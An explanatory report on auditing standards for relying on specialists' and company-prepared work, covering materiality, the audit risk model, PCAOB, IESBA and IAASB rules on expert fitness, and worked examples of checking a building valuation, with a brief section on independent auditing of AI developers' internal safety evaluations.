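# When Auditors May Rely on Specialists' or Developers' Own Results Without Redoing the Work

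## What an audit concludes and what counts as evidence

An audit is an independent check of information that one party has prepared and others will use. Its most developed form is the audit of a company's financial statements, which show what the company earned, owns and owes. The company's managers prepare the statements. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, gathers evidence about the statements and publishes an opinion for investors, lenders and others who cannot look at the company's books themselves. Auditors repeat only part of the work behind the statements. They rely on the company's records, its internal checks and valuations by people in other professions for the rest, and auditing standards set the conditions for doing so.

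The rest of this report refers repeatedly to three standard setters. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many other countries adopt. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues the British versions of the IAASB's standards.

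### The opinion and materiality

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which covers the auditor's general duties, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements as a whole present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. An auditor may conclude without reservations that they do (an unqualified opinion) only with enough good evidence. An auditor who cannot get that evidence must decline to give an opinion or resign. Some US audits also include an opinion on the company's internal controls (the approvals, reconciliations and similar checks that keep errors out of the accounts), but neither opinion certifies any single figure.

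The words "in all material respects" limit what the auditor looks for. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its test of materiality from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 US Supreme Court decision. Under that test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. To plan the work, the auditor has to express materiality as an amount of money. The auditor sets a lower amount for some accounts, such as those covering a company's dealings with its own directors, because even small errors there would matter to investors.

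The auditor also sets a smaller limit for each account, the tolerable misstatement, because errors add up. If materiality for the whole company is $1 million, three accounts that each overstate profit by $400,000 would together exceed it. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, shows how an auditor compares a partial check with such a limit. For example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a list of 1,000, or 50 items, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Multiplying by 20 gives a projected error of $60,000 for the whole list. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the auditor could not accept the account as it stood. A projected error of $10,000 would be well below that limit.

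An error can be material because of its size or its nature, but the PCAOB concedes that auditors ordinarily cannot design tests to find errors that are material only because of their nature.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Before giving an opinion on financial statements, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as a high but not absolute level of confidence. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) explains that reducing the remaining risk to zero is rarely possible or worth the cost, because auditors test selectively, internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

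ISAE 3000 applies to subjects other than historical financial information, such as a company's sustainability record or its compliance with a law. Misstatements about these subjects can be qualitative, and they include omissions. The reviewer (the "practitioner") can aim for reasonable assurance or for limited assurance, which involves fewer procedures and a higher risk of a wrong conclusion. For limited assurance, a practitioner might compare quarterly figures instead of monthly ones, or do less to test whether the underlying data are reliable.

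FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* also distinguishes the two levels by how the conclusion is worded. A reasonable-assurance report contains a positive conclusion that the information meets the criteria in all material respects. A limited-assurance report contains a negative conclusion that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest a material misstatement. The IAASB requires the limited-assurance report to summarize the procedures performed, because the negative conclusion is only as informative as those procedures, and limited assurance can range from a little above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB attaches no percentages to either level. It accepts that anything less than reasonable assurance may not be meaningful where a wrong conclusion would seriously harm users.

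Criteria that are unsuitable for a reasonable-assurance engagement are also unsuitable for a limited-assurance engagement, which provides less assurance.

### Seven ways of getting evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* and the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) describe the same seven procedures. The case of a company that keeps goods in a warehouse run by another firm can illustrate each one.

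| Procedure | What the auditor might do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the count sheets, or examine some of the goods | Goods on a shelf exist, but the company may not own them and they may have lost value |
| Observation | Watch staff count the goods | It covers one moment, and people may work differently when someone is watching |
| Inquiry | Ask the manager how the count went | The answer may be mistaken or untrue |
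| Outside confirmation | Get a written reply directly from the warehouse firm about what it holds | The firm may not know the condition of the goods |
| Recalculation | Multiply quantities by prices again | Correct arithmetic can start from wrong quantities |
| Analysis | Compare the stock with the year's purchases and sales | A wrong figure can still look plausible |
| Re-performance | Count the goods again independently | A second count by the same method can repeat a flaw in the method |

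Neither body puts the seven in a fixed order of merit. What they rank is the evidence, by its relevance and its reliability.

Whether evidence is relevant depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. An auditor who worries that a company has hidden some of its debts learns little by checking the debts already on the books. Payments made after the year's end, unpaid invoices and suppliers' own statements are better places to look.

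Reliability depends mostly on where the evidence came from and how it reached the auditor. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, because an outsider usually has less reason to distort it. What auditors see for themselves is more reliable than what they hear about or infer, and originals are more reliable than copies. The FRC adds that written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence, so minutes taken during a meeting are more reliable than someone's later account of it. A company's own records are more reliable when it has effective controls over them, and under the PCAOB's rules an auditor who uses such records must test either their accuracy and completeness or the controls that protect them. Similar care applies to electronic information that the company received from an outsider and passed to the auditor,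 since the company could have changed it.

All of this has exceptions. An independent source may know too little about the matter, and a highly qualified specialist may lack objectivity. Collecting more weak documents of the same kind does not make up for their poor quality. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is worth more, and when two sources conflict, the auditor has to investigate why.

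The IAASB is revising the international rules on audit evidence. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) include a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging relevance and reliability. Comments are open until December 15, 2026 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026), and the target for final standards is the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

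### Why inquiry alone is weak

Auditors question company staff throughout an audit and often use the answers to decide where to look next. But the PCAOB does not accept these answers alone as enough to conclude that a control works, or to reduce the risk of missing a material error to an acceptable level. The FRC takes nearly the same position, though it notes that an answer may well reveal an error. A clerk might admit, for example, that nobody checked the invoices in August. But if the clerk says that somebody checked them all, that does not establish that the invoices are right.

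The person answering an auditor's question often did the work or gains if it looks good. Even an honest employee may describe the procedure in the manual without knowing that colleagues skip a step. Auditors therefore look for other evidence that would exist if the answer were true, such as dated signatures on the August invoices. This doesn't require them to suspect anyone, because under the PCAOB's rule on professional skepticism, auditors assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

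Sometimes an auditor can find little evidence beyond what managers say. If they say they intend to keep a building for ten years, no document can prove it. The FRC suggests looking at whether they carried out their stated plans in the past, what reasons they give now and whether they are able to carry out this plan. The auditor may also ask for a written representation, a formal statement by the company that something is true. This puts the claim on record, though it still comes from the company, and a refusal to sign it also counts as evidence.

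### The audit risk model

The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on how much risk the auditor can accept. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on financial statements that are materially misstated. Its components are the risk that a misstatement arises (inherent risk), that the company's controls don't prevent or catch it (control risk), and that the auditor doesn't catch it either (detection risk). The first two depend on the company, and the auditor can only assess them, but the auditor can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work.

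The PCAOB's sampling standard expresses this as a multiplication:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk the auditor will accept for one account, IR is inherent risk, and CR is control risk. AP and TD are the two parts of detection risk. AP is the chance that analysis and other supporting tests miss an error, and TD is the chance that detailed tests of individual items miss it.

Suppose the acceptable audit risk is 5%. The auditor assumes the worst about inherent risk (100%) and judges that the company's controls would catch a material error about half the time, so control risk is 50%. There is therefore a 50% chance that a material error exists and has passed the controls. With no supporting tests, AP (the risk that such tests miss the error) is 100%, so the detailed tests may miss an error at most 5% ÷ 50% = 10% of the time. Out of 100 such accounts, 50 would reach the auditor with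 a material error, and the auditor would find 45 of the errors and miss five.

Other assumptions change the answer a good deal. The figures below keep audit risk at 5% and inherent risk at 100%.

| Chance that controls miss the error | Chance that supporting tests miss it | Highest acceptable chance that detailed tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
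| 50% | 30% | 33% |
| 30% | 10% | Detailed tests may be unnecessary |

In the last row the first two chances multiply to 3%, already below the 5% limit.

The PCAOB presents the model as a planning aid that some auditors find useful, and warns that it leaves out some factors. Its inputs are judgments. The model also does not account for the possibility that the auditor picks the wrong test or fails to recognize an obvious error, and a larger sample would not fix either problem.

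Relying on other people's work affects this calculation through its inputs. An auditor might set control risk at 50% because the company's own checkers reported that the controls work. If the controls actually catch nothing, detailed tests that miss 10% of errors leave an audit risk of 10% instead of the intended 5%. Shared mistakes are worse, because multiplying the risks assumes they are independent, and they aren't if the company's control and the auditor's test both use the same faulty valuation. In the extreme case, the test misses every error that the control missed, so audit risk is 50% even if the control does catch half of all errors.

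### Why auditors rely on others, and what they lose

Auditors often rely on other people's work because they lack the expertise to do it themselves. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* (2019) lists subjects outside an accountant's training, including the value of jewelry or complex financial instruments, the size of an oil reserve, the future cost of insurance claims, and the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. An auditor can sometimes learn enough about a field through study or experience with similar companies. Otherwise the audit needs a specialist, and the company has often already used one of its own.

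Cost and time matter even when the auditor has the skill to redo the work. The PCAOB justifies sampling on the ground that auditors weigh the expense and delay of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. The same reasoning supports using a competent check someone else has already made. A complete second valuation of every property a company owns might take months and still end in a difference of professional opinion.

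In exchange, the auditor gives up direct knowledge. The evidence is now a report on work the auditor did not see, and an auditor who lacks the skill to do that work may also lack the skill to notice a mistake in it. The evidence may also be less independent. A specialist employed by the company has an obvious interest, and even an outside specialist may have used figures from the company, so that two pieces of evidence that seem separate come from the same source. The FRC lets an auditor who brings in a specialist accept the specialist's findings after evaluating the work, but the auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion. The required checks depend on who the helper is and whom the helper works for.

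### Internal safety evaluations at AI developers

An internal safety evaluation is a test that an AI developer runs on its own model to assess its dangerous abilities, behavior or safeguards. For example, the developer might give the model hacking tasks to see how much it could help an attacker, or try to persuade it to answer requests that its safeguards should make it refuse. Outsiders usually learn the results from what the developer chooses to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this is too little for the users, insurers, investors and policymakers who bear the consequences. Published material rarely shows the exact test conditions or whether the result holds outside the test, and readers cannot tell if the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not fully solve the problem,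 because some details are confidential for good reason and need an expert to interpret. They propose that independent auditors examine the non-public evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Each audit would provide one of four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes the company's claims on trust.

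## Identifying whose work it is and whether they are fit to be relied on

An auditor's duties depend first on whose work it is. Suppose an appraiser values a company's office building. If the company hired the appraiser to produce a figure for its accounts, the auditor has to check the valuation, but if the auditor hired the appraiser to test the company's figure, the valuation is part of the audit. Auditing standards treat the two appraisers differently even if they have the same training and use the same method. The auditor therefore establishes whom the specialist works for before judging whether the specialist is fit for the job.

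### Six kinds of helper

In the table, ISA numbers refer to the IAASB's International Standards on Auditing and AS numbers to the PCAOB's standards. An assumption is significant if a plausible change in it would materially change the result.

| Whose work it is | Governing rule | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Company's specialist, such as an appraiser or engineer whom the company employs or hires | AS 1105, Appendix A; ISA 500 | Assess the specialist's skill and ties to the company, and evaluate the work, including its data, significant assumptions and methods |
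| Specialist on the auditor's own staff | AS 1201, Appendix C; ISA 620 | Choose someone qualified and independent, agree on the work, then supervise and review it |
| Outside specialist whom the auditor hires | AS 1210; ISA 620 | Assess the specialist's skill and objectivity, agree on the work and review the results |
| Internal audit, the company's own checking function | AS 2605; ISA 610 | Assess its competence and objectivity, and test some of its work |
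| Another audit firm, such as one that audits a foreign subsidiary | AS 1201 and AS 1206; ISA 600 | Supervise the other firm's work and take responsibility for it; under AS 1206, the lead auditor may instead divide the responsibility and disclose this |
| Service provider, such as a payroll processor | AS 2601; ISA 402 | Learn how the provider's controls affect the company's accounts, and check that any report on them comes from a competent, independent auditor and covers the right controls and period |

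A service provider may have hundreds of clients, and it would be wasteful for every client's auditor to inspect it. Many providers therefore hire one auditor to examine their controls and write a report that all the clients' auditors can use. In the United States this is called a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. An auditor who wants to rely on the controls needs a type 2 report, which also covers whether the controls worked over a period.

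It is not always clear whether a specialist is an external expert or a member of the audit team. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an international ethics code for accountants, and in *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) its staff classify specialists by what they do on the audit. An outside computer specialist who carries out audit procedures is a member of the audit team and must be independent of the company, even if the audit firm does not employ them. The same applies to someone who gives the team formal advice on a difficult question and can directly influence the outcome. An external expert is an outsider who does neither, but whose work in another field helps the auditor get evidence.

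Under this test, two appraisers hired by the same auditor can fall into different categories. An appraiser who reviews the company's valuation under the auditor's direction is performing audit procedures and is part of the audit team, while one who gives a separate opinion on the building's value is an external expert. The PCAOB's rule for hired specialists covers both kinds of assignment, so an auditor working under both sets of rules has to classify the appraiser twice.

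Other cases depend on the field of expertise. The PCAOB regards income tax and information technology (IT) as specialized parts of accounting and auditing, and an auditor who brings in a tax or IT expert must supervise that person as a member of the team. The FRC's British version of ISA 620 treats knowing how to account for deferred tax as accounting expertise, but an expert in tax law has legal expertise and counts as a specialist.

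The compiler of a published index that anyone can use, such as an index of office rents, is not the auditor's expert, because the auditor did not commission the work. The IESBA staff also exclude specialists in the client's own actuarial department, whose work they treat as information from management.

### Why the PCAOB separated company's specialists from the auditor's

For many years, the PCAOB's rule gave auditors the same duties toward a company's appraiser as toward an appraiser they had hired themselves. Only specialists on the auditor's own staff came under the stricter rules for supervising the audit team. The rule dated from the early 1970s, when auditors used specialists mainly for pension obligations, insurance reserves, and oil and mineral reserves. *Amendments to Auditing Standards for Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* (PCAOB, 2018) explains why the board thought the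 rule had to change.

Its first reason was that a single set of duties ignored the difference between the two kinds of specialist. A company's specialist helps produce the accounts, and an auditor's specialist helps check them.

The board also thought auditors' duties were too light when they used the work of a company's specialist. An auditor had to understand the specialist's methods and assumptions, test the data that the company had supplied, and consider whether the findings supported the accounts. But except for fair-value estimates, the auditor did not have to judge whether the assumptions were reasonable, and so could record a mining engineer's assumed recovery rate without asking whether it made sense. Under the rule, the specialist was responsible for the soundness of the methods, and auditors would ordinarily use the findings unless they seemed unreasonable.

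Practice varied as a result. Smaller audit firms typically sent the company's specialist a questionnaire about qualifications and ties to the company, and did not evaluate the specialist's methods. Larger firms generally did evaluate them, often with help from specialists on their own staff. PCAOB inspectors also found that some auditors had skipped even steps the old rule required, such as testing the company's data or checking the specialist's qualifications. Auditors more often mishandled the work of their own specialists, but some firms had reduced these failures. The inspectors saw no similar change for companies' specialists.

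One commenter objected that nothing clearly linked these failures to the standards. The objection has some force, since an auditor who ignores a lenient rule may also ignore a strict one, and the PCAOB did not expect its reform to end the failures. The PCAOB's stronger argument was that even auditors who obeyed the old rule could accept the conclusions of a company's specialist without evaluating the work behind them, which better enforcement would not have changed.

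Two commenters read the 2017 draft as requiring auditors to redo the specialist's work, which one of them thought was beyond most auditors' expertise. The board still required auditors to evaluate the work but removed the word "test", except where it applied to company-produced data. It also clarified that auditors need not repeat the specialist's work or check that it meets every technical rule in the specialist's field.

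Duff & Phelps, a valuation firm, warned that companies might spend less on their own specialists if they expected the auditor's specialist to do extensive testing. The board thought this effect would be small, because companies control what their own specialists do but not what the auditor's specialists do. It also noted that the new rules do not require an auditor to bring in a second specialist. In the audits that PCAOB inspectors examined in 2017, auditors used a company's specialist without one of their own only 6% to 10% of the time, depending on the type of firm.

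The board adopted the reform in December 2018, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved it on July 1, 2019, according to the PCAOB's *Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists*. It applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2020. The rules for a company's specialists are now in an appendix to the standard on audit evidence. The rules for specialists the auditor hires closely follow those for specialists on the auditor's staff. In both cases, the auditor must agree with the specialist on who will test the data and evaluate the assumptions and methods, and must then review the results.

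One remaining difference is that a staff specialist must be independent of the company, like everyone else on the audit team, while the auditor assesses a hired specialist's objectivity, which is a matter of degree.

### Competence, capability and objectivity

International standards divide fitness into competence, capability and objectivity. The FRC defines competence as the nature and level of a person's expertise, and capability as the ability to use it on the job at hand. Objectivity concerns how bias, a conflict of interest or other people's influence may affect the person's judgment. The PCAOB's standards use the phrase "knowledge, skill, and ability" and have no separate test of capability.

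Auditors usually begin with competence, by checking that the specialist's licenses, experience and reputation match the task. An actuary who specializes in property insurance may know little about pensions, and a skilled business appraiser may not know the valuation rules for financial statements. IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* lists other evidence, including any published disciplinary action and whether the expert can explain the inputs, assumptions and methods behind the work. Such explanations help auditors from outside the field, who may be unable to judge a technical report but can notice when its author has no clear reason for a number.

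The PCAOB ranks evidence of a specialist's credentials as it ranks other evidence, giving more weight to independent sources and to the auditor's experience with the specialist's earlier work than to the specialist's own unsupported account.

An auditor can't judge a specialist by the employer's reputation alone. A respected appraisal firm probably hires qualified people, but the auditor may never have met the person it assigns. An appraiser the auditor knows well may also move to an unfamiliar firm. The FRC advises looking at both the individual and the organization, including the organization's quality controls.

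In a new field, much of this evidence may not exist. There may be no license, professional body or agreed standard for the work, as in much of AI safety testing. The IESBA staff do not require the auditor to hire a second expert to assess the first. They expect the auditor to use judgment and to ask whether a reasonable, informed outsider would reach the same conclusion.

Capability depends on practical matters such as time, staff and location. An excellent appraiser with two weeks to inspect 60 buildings in five countries may not be capable of doing the job properly. If the appraiser brings in a second expert to finish on time, the auditor has to consider the second expert's skills and objectivity too. The IESBA staff treat the second expert as part of the first one's resources.

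The assessment continues after the work begins. For example, a change in the scope of a valuation could require an appraiser to value a type of property they do not know. The IESBA requires a new evaluation whenever new information or changed circumstances make one necessary.

### How an appraiser's fee and ties count

Nearly all specialists work for pay, so a fee alone does not make one unfit. How the parties set the fee matters more. If the appraiser of the office building charges a flat $50,000, the fee is the same whether the building is valued at $40 million or $60 million. If the appraiser instead charges 0.1% of the value, the fee is $40,000 at the lower valuation and $60,000 at the higher one. The appraiser then gains from a high valuation, and so does a company that wants to look richer.

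According to the PCAOB, a company may be able to influence its specialist if, for example, the specialist's pay depends partly on the outcome. Under the IESBA code, the auditor considers whether an external expert is charging a contingent fee and what that fee depends on.

A flat fee can also be a problem if the specialist depends on it. A sole appraiser who earns $100,000 a year has reason to fear losing a client who pays $50,000, because that is half the appraiser's income. The same fee matters little to a firm with $20 million in annual revenue.

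Ties other than fees can influence an appraiser too. The appraiser may own shares in the company, have a relative in its management or do other business with it. Past work can also create a less obvious conflict: if the appraiser advised the company on what to pay for the building, a low valuation now would suggest that the advice was bad. The IESBA calls this a self-review threat, and it can arise even when the appraiser has no money at stake.

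Britain's FRC notes that no safeguard may be enough if the specialist an auditor proposes to use played a significant part in preparing the information under audit. For example, an appraiser who valued an asset for the company could hardly give the auditor an independent check on that valuation.

Auditors can learn about a specialist's ties to the company from contracts, questionnaires, the company itself, or disclosures that the specialist's profession requires. The IESBA goes further for outside experts and requires auditors who use them to ask for certain information in writing. In every audit, this covers financial interests in the company, conflicts of interest, and past or current work for the company. If the client is a public interest entity, such as a listed company, the list grows to 15 items, adding loans, close business relationships, fees and dependence on them, gifts, litigation,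 jobs at the company, public statements in its favor, and the length of the relationship. Several items also cover the expert's immediate family and employer, and everyone on the expert's team must answer too.

The answers must cover the time from the start of the accounting period until the expert finishes the work. An appraiser who finishes on February 10, 2028, for the 2027 accounts of a company whose year ends in December, would report on interests held at any time since January 1, 2027. The IESBA staff explain that fully matching the audit team's independence period, which runs until the audit ends, would have been impracticable because experts usually finish earlier. If the expert reports a change before the auditor issues the audit report, the auditor has to reconsider.

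Like a company's written representations, these answers put claims on record but depend on the expert's honesty, since an expert who wants to hide a shareholding can leave it off the form.

### The PCAOB's sliding scale

Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor may use the work of a company's own specialist even if the company influences that specialist, but the auditor then needs more persuasive evidence. Four factors determine how persuasive the evidence must be: how much the auditor's conclusion depends on the specialist's work, how high the risk of a material error is, how skilled the specialist is, and how far the company can affect the specialist's judgments. The first two also determine how thoroughly the auditor must look into the specialist's qualifications and ties to the company.

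The PCAOB staff's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) illustrates the scale with examples. In one, an oil company employs an experienced engineer to estimate its reserves. The engineer reports to the chief financial officer, and much of the engineer's pay depends on the company's earnings. The estimate affects several parts of the accounts, and the auditor considers the risk of error high. The auditor therefore has to closely examine the data, assumptions and methods that matter most to the estimate.

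In a contrasting example, an actuary calculates a manufacturer's pension obligation. The risk is again high, and the auditor's conclusion depends on the work. But the actuary is experienced, belongs to a respected firm with many clients and has no other relationship with the manufacturer. The auditor still evaluates the calculation, but with less effort than if the actuary were less skilled or the company could influence the actuary.

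A specialist employed by the company is not automatically at the bottom of the scale, because the staff accept that pay policies, reporting lines and other measures can protect an employee's judgment from management. If the oil company paid its engineer a fixed salary and had the engineer report to someone with no stake in the estimate, the auditor might need less evidence. An auditor with serious doubts may decide not to use the specialist's work, and may consider whether the problem reflects a weakness in the company's internal controls.

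The scale works differently for a specialist the auditor hires. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* sets a minimum level of skill, below which the auditor should not use the specialist's work, but no minimum for objectivity. If the specialist has a tie to the company that affects objectivity, the auditor should either do more to evaluate the data, assumptions and methods or hire someone else. If objectivity is low, the auditor should treat the work as if it came from the company's own specialist.

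For example, the auditor's appraiser may work for a firm that owns a large share of the company. The PCAOB cites such ownership as a case where objectivity might be low. The auditor can still use the valuation, but loses most of the benefit of hiring a separate appraiser.

The 2017 draft seemed to offer only a yes or no answer on objectivity. Some commenters wanted auditors to be able to use a less objective specialist if they did additional work, and others feared a shortage of qualified people. The board adopted a scale instead, partly for these reasons. The scale also avoids forbidding all use of an outsider with some tie to the company, which would be strange because auditors may use evidence from the company's own employees, whose ties are stronger.

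### The IESBA's ban on unfit external experts

The IESBA chose a firmer rule. All 17 members present voted for it in December 2024, according to IESBA's *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), which sets out the board's reasons. The IESBA code prohibits an accountant from using an external expert's work in three situations:

- The accountant cannot determine whether the expert is competent, capable and objective.
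- The accountant determines that the expert lacks the necessary competence or capability.
- Threats to the expert's objectivity remain above an acceptable level, and nothing can reduce them enough.

In the first situation, missing information is as serious as bad information. If an appraiser refuses to say who owns the appraisal firm, and the auditor cannot judge the appraiser's objectivity without knowing, the auditor cannot use the valuation. Under the PCAOB's scale, an auditor in doubt could instead examine the valuation more closely.

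A tie to the company does not automatically trigger the ban, because the auditor may be able to remove or reduce the threat. An expert might sell enough shares that the remaining holding is no longer material, end a business relationship, or return a gift. The auditor might also give the affected part of the work to another expert, or ask a qualified person to evaluate the first expert's work.

This last safeguard makes the two systems more alike, since a review by a qualified person also provides more evidence. They differ most when a serious tie remains. If the appraiser's firm keeps its large stake in the company, an auditor under PCAOB standards can use the valuation after checking it as they would the company's own, but an auditor under the IESBA code cannot use it unless some safeguard reduces the threat to an acceptable level.

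The case for the ban is that readers of an audit report expect an expert who checks the company's figure for the auditor to be independent of the company, though they know the company's own appraiser works for it. The IESBA cites these higher expectations when it asks for the extra disclosures. More checking may also not fix the problem if the auditor lacks the skill to find a bias in the appraiser's assumptions.

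The PCAOB's approach is more practical where experts are scarce. If only three people can value a certain kind of mine, and all have worked for its owner, a strict ban could leave the auditor with no expert. The IESBA's safeguards reduce this risk but cannot remove it, and the auditor still needs enough evidence for an opinion, with or without an expert.

An expert may start work before the auditor has finished evaluating them, for instance because of a tight deadline. The IESBA staff warn that the auditor could then feel pressure to approve someone who has already done much of the work. The ban still applies, so an auditor who lets an expert start early risks paying for a valuation that the audit cannot use.

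The ban covers only external experts whose work the auditor uses, and does not stop an auditor from using the work of a company's specialist as evidence. Under a parallel rule, however, a company accountant who uses an outside expert to help prepare a report must assess the same three qualities and cannot use an expert who fails the assessment.

### The IAASB's amendments of January 2026

The IAASB then brought its own standards into line with the ethics code. ISA 620 already required auditors to evaluate an expert's competence, capability and objectivity, and the board considered it implicit that auditors could not use the work of an expert who failed that evaluation. In January 2026 the board published an amendment that made the ban explicit in new paragraph 9A. All 16 members voted for it, and the staff set out the reasoning in IAASB (2026).

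The board's first draft, published in April 2025, put the point only in the guidance accompanying the standard. It drew 50 responses. Several respondents, including the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, a group of national audit regulators, wanted an explicit requirement. They argued that this would make practice more consistent, including in countries that have not adopted the IESBA code. The board agreed. The amendment adds more in those countries because auditors there may have had no explicit ban before.

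The regulators' group also wanted ISA 620 to require written information from external experts about their interests. The IAASB declined because some ethics codes do not call for written information and it aimed only to keep the two sets of standards compatible. An auditor must consider whether the applicable ethics code has rules on experts, and follow them if it does. So in a country without such rules, the ban will apply but the IESBA's long list of written questions may not. The FRC already requires auditors of public interest entities in Britain to get a confirmation of independence from any external expert they use.

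The ban also applies beyond full audits. The board added it to ISAE 3000, which covers subjects such as compliance with a law, and to the standards for two services that are more limited than an audit. In one of these, the review of financial statements, practitioners previously had no express duty to evaluate an expert's fitness.

The IAASB's amendments and the IESBA's rules both take effect on December 15, 2026, but the IAASB applies that date differently depending on the type of work. For audits and reviews of financial statements, the amendments cover accounting periods that begin on or after that date. A company whose year starts on January 1 will first come under them for its 2027 accounts, which its auditor will normally report on in early 2028. The old text applies to the audit of its 2026 accounts, even though the auditor will do much of that work in 2027. For other assurance work,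 the amendments cover engagements that begin on or after the effective date, so an ISAE 3000 engagement that begins on December 20, 2026, is subject to the ban.

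## Checking a specialist's valuation without redoing it

An auditor who has found a company's appraiser competent, and not too dependent on the company, still has to check the valuation itself. In the US, the PCAOB expects the auditor to decide whether the appraiser's work provides enough good evidence that the figure in the accounts follows the accounting rules. The auditor does not have to value the building again. ISA 500, the international standard, requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expert's work is appropriate as evidence, to the extent that the work's importance to the audit makes this necessary.

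### One assumption, $10.9 million

Suppose an office building earns $6.0 million a year after running costs. The company's appraiser divides this income by a yield, the annual return that buyers of similar buildings expect on the price they pay:

value = annual income ÷ yield

| Yield | Value of the building | Difference from the company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $133.3 million | +$13.3 million |
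| 4.9% | $122.4 million | +$2.4 million |
| 5.0% (company's figure) | $120.0 million | none |
| 5.1% | $117.6 million | −$2.4 million |
| 5.5% | $109.1 million | −$10.9 million |

The auditor has set materiality at $3 million. Raising the yield by half a point lowers the value by more than three times that amount, and raising it to about 5.13% is enough to lower the value by $3 million.

Ordinary arithmetic errors matter much less. If a mistake in adding up the rents overstated annual income by $20,000, the valuation would be $400,000 too high. The error would have to be about $545,000 a year, or 9% of income, to have the same effect as the half point. An auditor who recalculated the whole appraisal and found every sum correct would still know almost nothing about the main risk.

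### Testing the data

The auditor starts with the figures the company gave the appraiser, and the PCAOB requires the auditor to test whether they are accurate and complete. For the building, these figures would include a list of tenants with each one's space, rent and lease end date. The auditor can check accuracy by comparing entries with signed leases and bank receipts. Completeness is harder to check because the auditor is looking for things missing from the list, such as a letter promising a tenant six months without rent. Correspondence with tenants and receipts from after the year's end are good places to look.

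Data not measured in dollars need the same care. Suppose the appraiser calculated the income as 20,000 square meters at $300 each, but the building has only 19,400 square meters. Income falls to $5.82 million and the value to $116.4 million. The $3.6 million difference in value is material, even though the rent per square meter is right.

The auditor evaluates the relevance and reliability of data from outside the company. The appraiser may have taken the 5% yield from three recent sales, at 4.9%, 5.0% and 5.1%. If a broker's list shows two more sales nearby, at 5.5% and 5.6%, the average of all five is 5.22%, and the building is worth $114.9 million. The appraiser may have had a good reason to leave those two out, perhaps because the buildings were old or half empty. But the auditor has to ask, because the selection can be misleading even if each of the three yields is accurate.

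PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the standard on accounting estimates, covers a similar problem in more detail. Companies often buy prices for bonds and other financial instruments from a pricing service. The auditor considers whether the service has experience with that type of instrument, whether its method fits the accounting rules and whether the company can influence the service. If the service based its price on trades in similar instruments, the auditor also evaluates how it chose those trades and why it considered them comparable. If there were no recent trades in the instrument or similar ones, the auditor has to examine the valuation method and its inputs. When a service prices a group of similar instruments by the same process, the auditor can evaluate that process once for the whole group.

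### Evaluating the method

The specialist's method has to suit the circumstances and the accounting rules. If the rules prescribe a single method, checking that the specialist followed it is usually enough. If they allow several, the auditor also considers the nature of the asset and what they know about the company. Dividing income by a yield makes sense for a rented office building because buyers are paying for the rental income. The cost of rebuilding it may be far from what a buyer would pay.

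A specialist can also misapply a suitable method. If an asset must be valued as of December 31, a yield from the market's peak in June is the wrong input, however carefully the appraiser measured it. Under PCAOB standards, this check therefore also covers whether the specialist selected and adjusted the data, and selected the assumptions, in line with the accounting rules.

Several commenters on the PCAOB's 2017 draft asked what an auditor should do when an outside specialist keeps its model secret. The board answered that the auditor does not need access to the model but does need enough information to assess whether it conforms to the accounting rules. The auditor might read the specialist's description of the model, test the company's controls for reviewing the specialist's work, or examine the model's inputs and outputs, using a different model for comparison if necessary. Suppose an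 appraiser's secret model turns $6.0 million of income and a 5% yield into a value of $131 million. Dividing the income by the yield gives $120 million, so the auditor can ask what accounts for the other $11 million. There might be a sound explanation, such as rent increases already written into the leases.

### Challenging the significant assumptions

An appraisal may contain dozens of assumptions, and the auditor concentrates on the significant ones. The PCAOB gives four signs that an assumption is significant:

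- A small change in it can cause a large change in the estimate.
- It is open to manipulation or bias.
- It involves data that nobody can observe, or the company's own adjustments to data that people can observe.
- It depends on what the company intends to do and is able to do.

The building's yield clearly has the first of these features. It may well have the next two, because no two buildings are identical and the appraiser has to adjust the yields from other sales.

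How the auditor tests an assumption depends on where it came from. If the specialist developed it, the auditor compares it with other relevant information. The PCAOB mentions what people in the specialist's field generally assume, the specialist's support for the assumption, economic conditions, market data, and the company's strategy and past experience. Comparing it with the assumptions behind other estimates in the same accounts can be especially useful, and the PCAOB mentions these too. For example, an appraiser might assume that every tenant will stay, while the company, in estimating its bad debts, assumes that two of them are about to go bankrupt. The auditor can see that these assumptions can't both be right without knowing anything about property valuation.

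If the company's managers supplied an assumption used in a specialist's report, the auditor treats it like any other company assumption. The managers need a reasonable basis for the assumption and, if they chose it from a range, for that choice.

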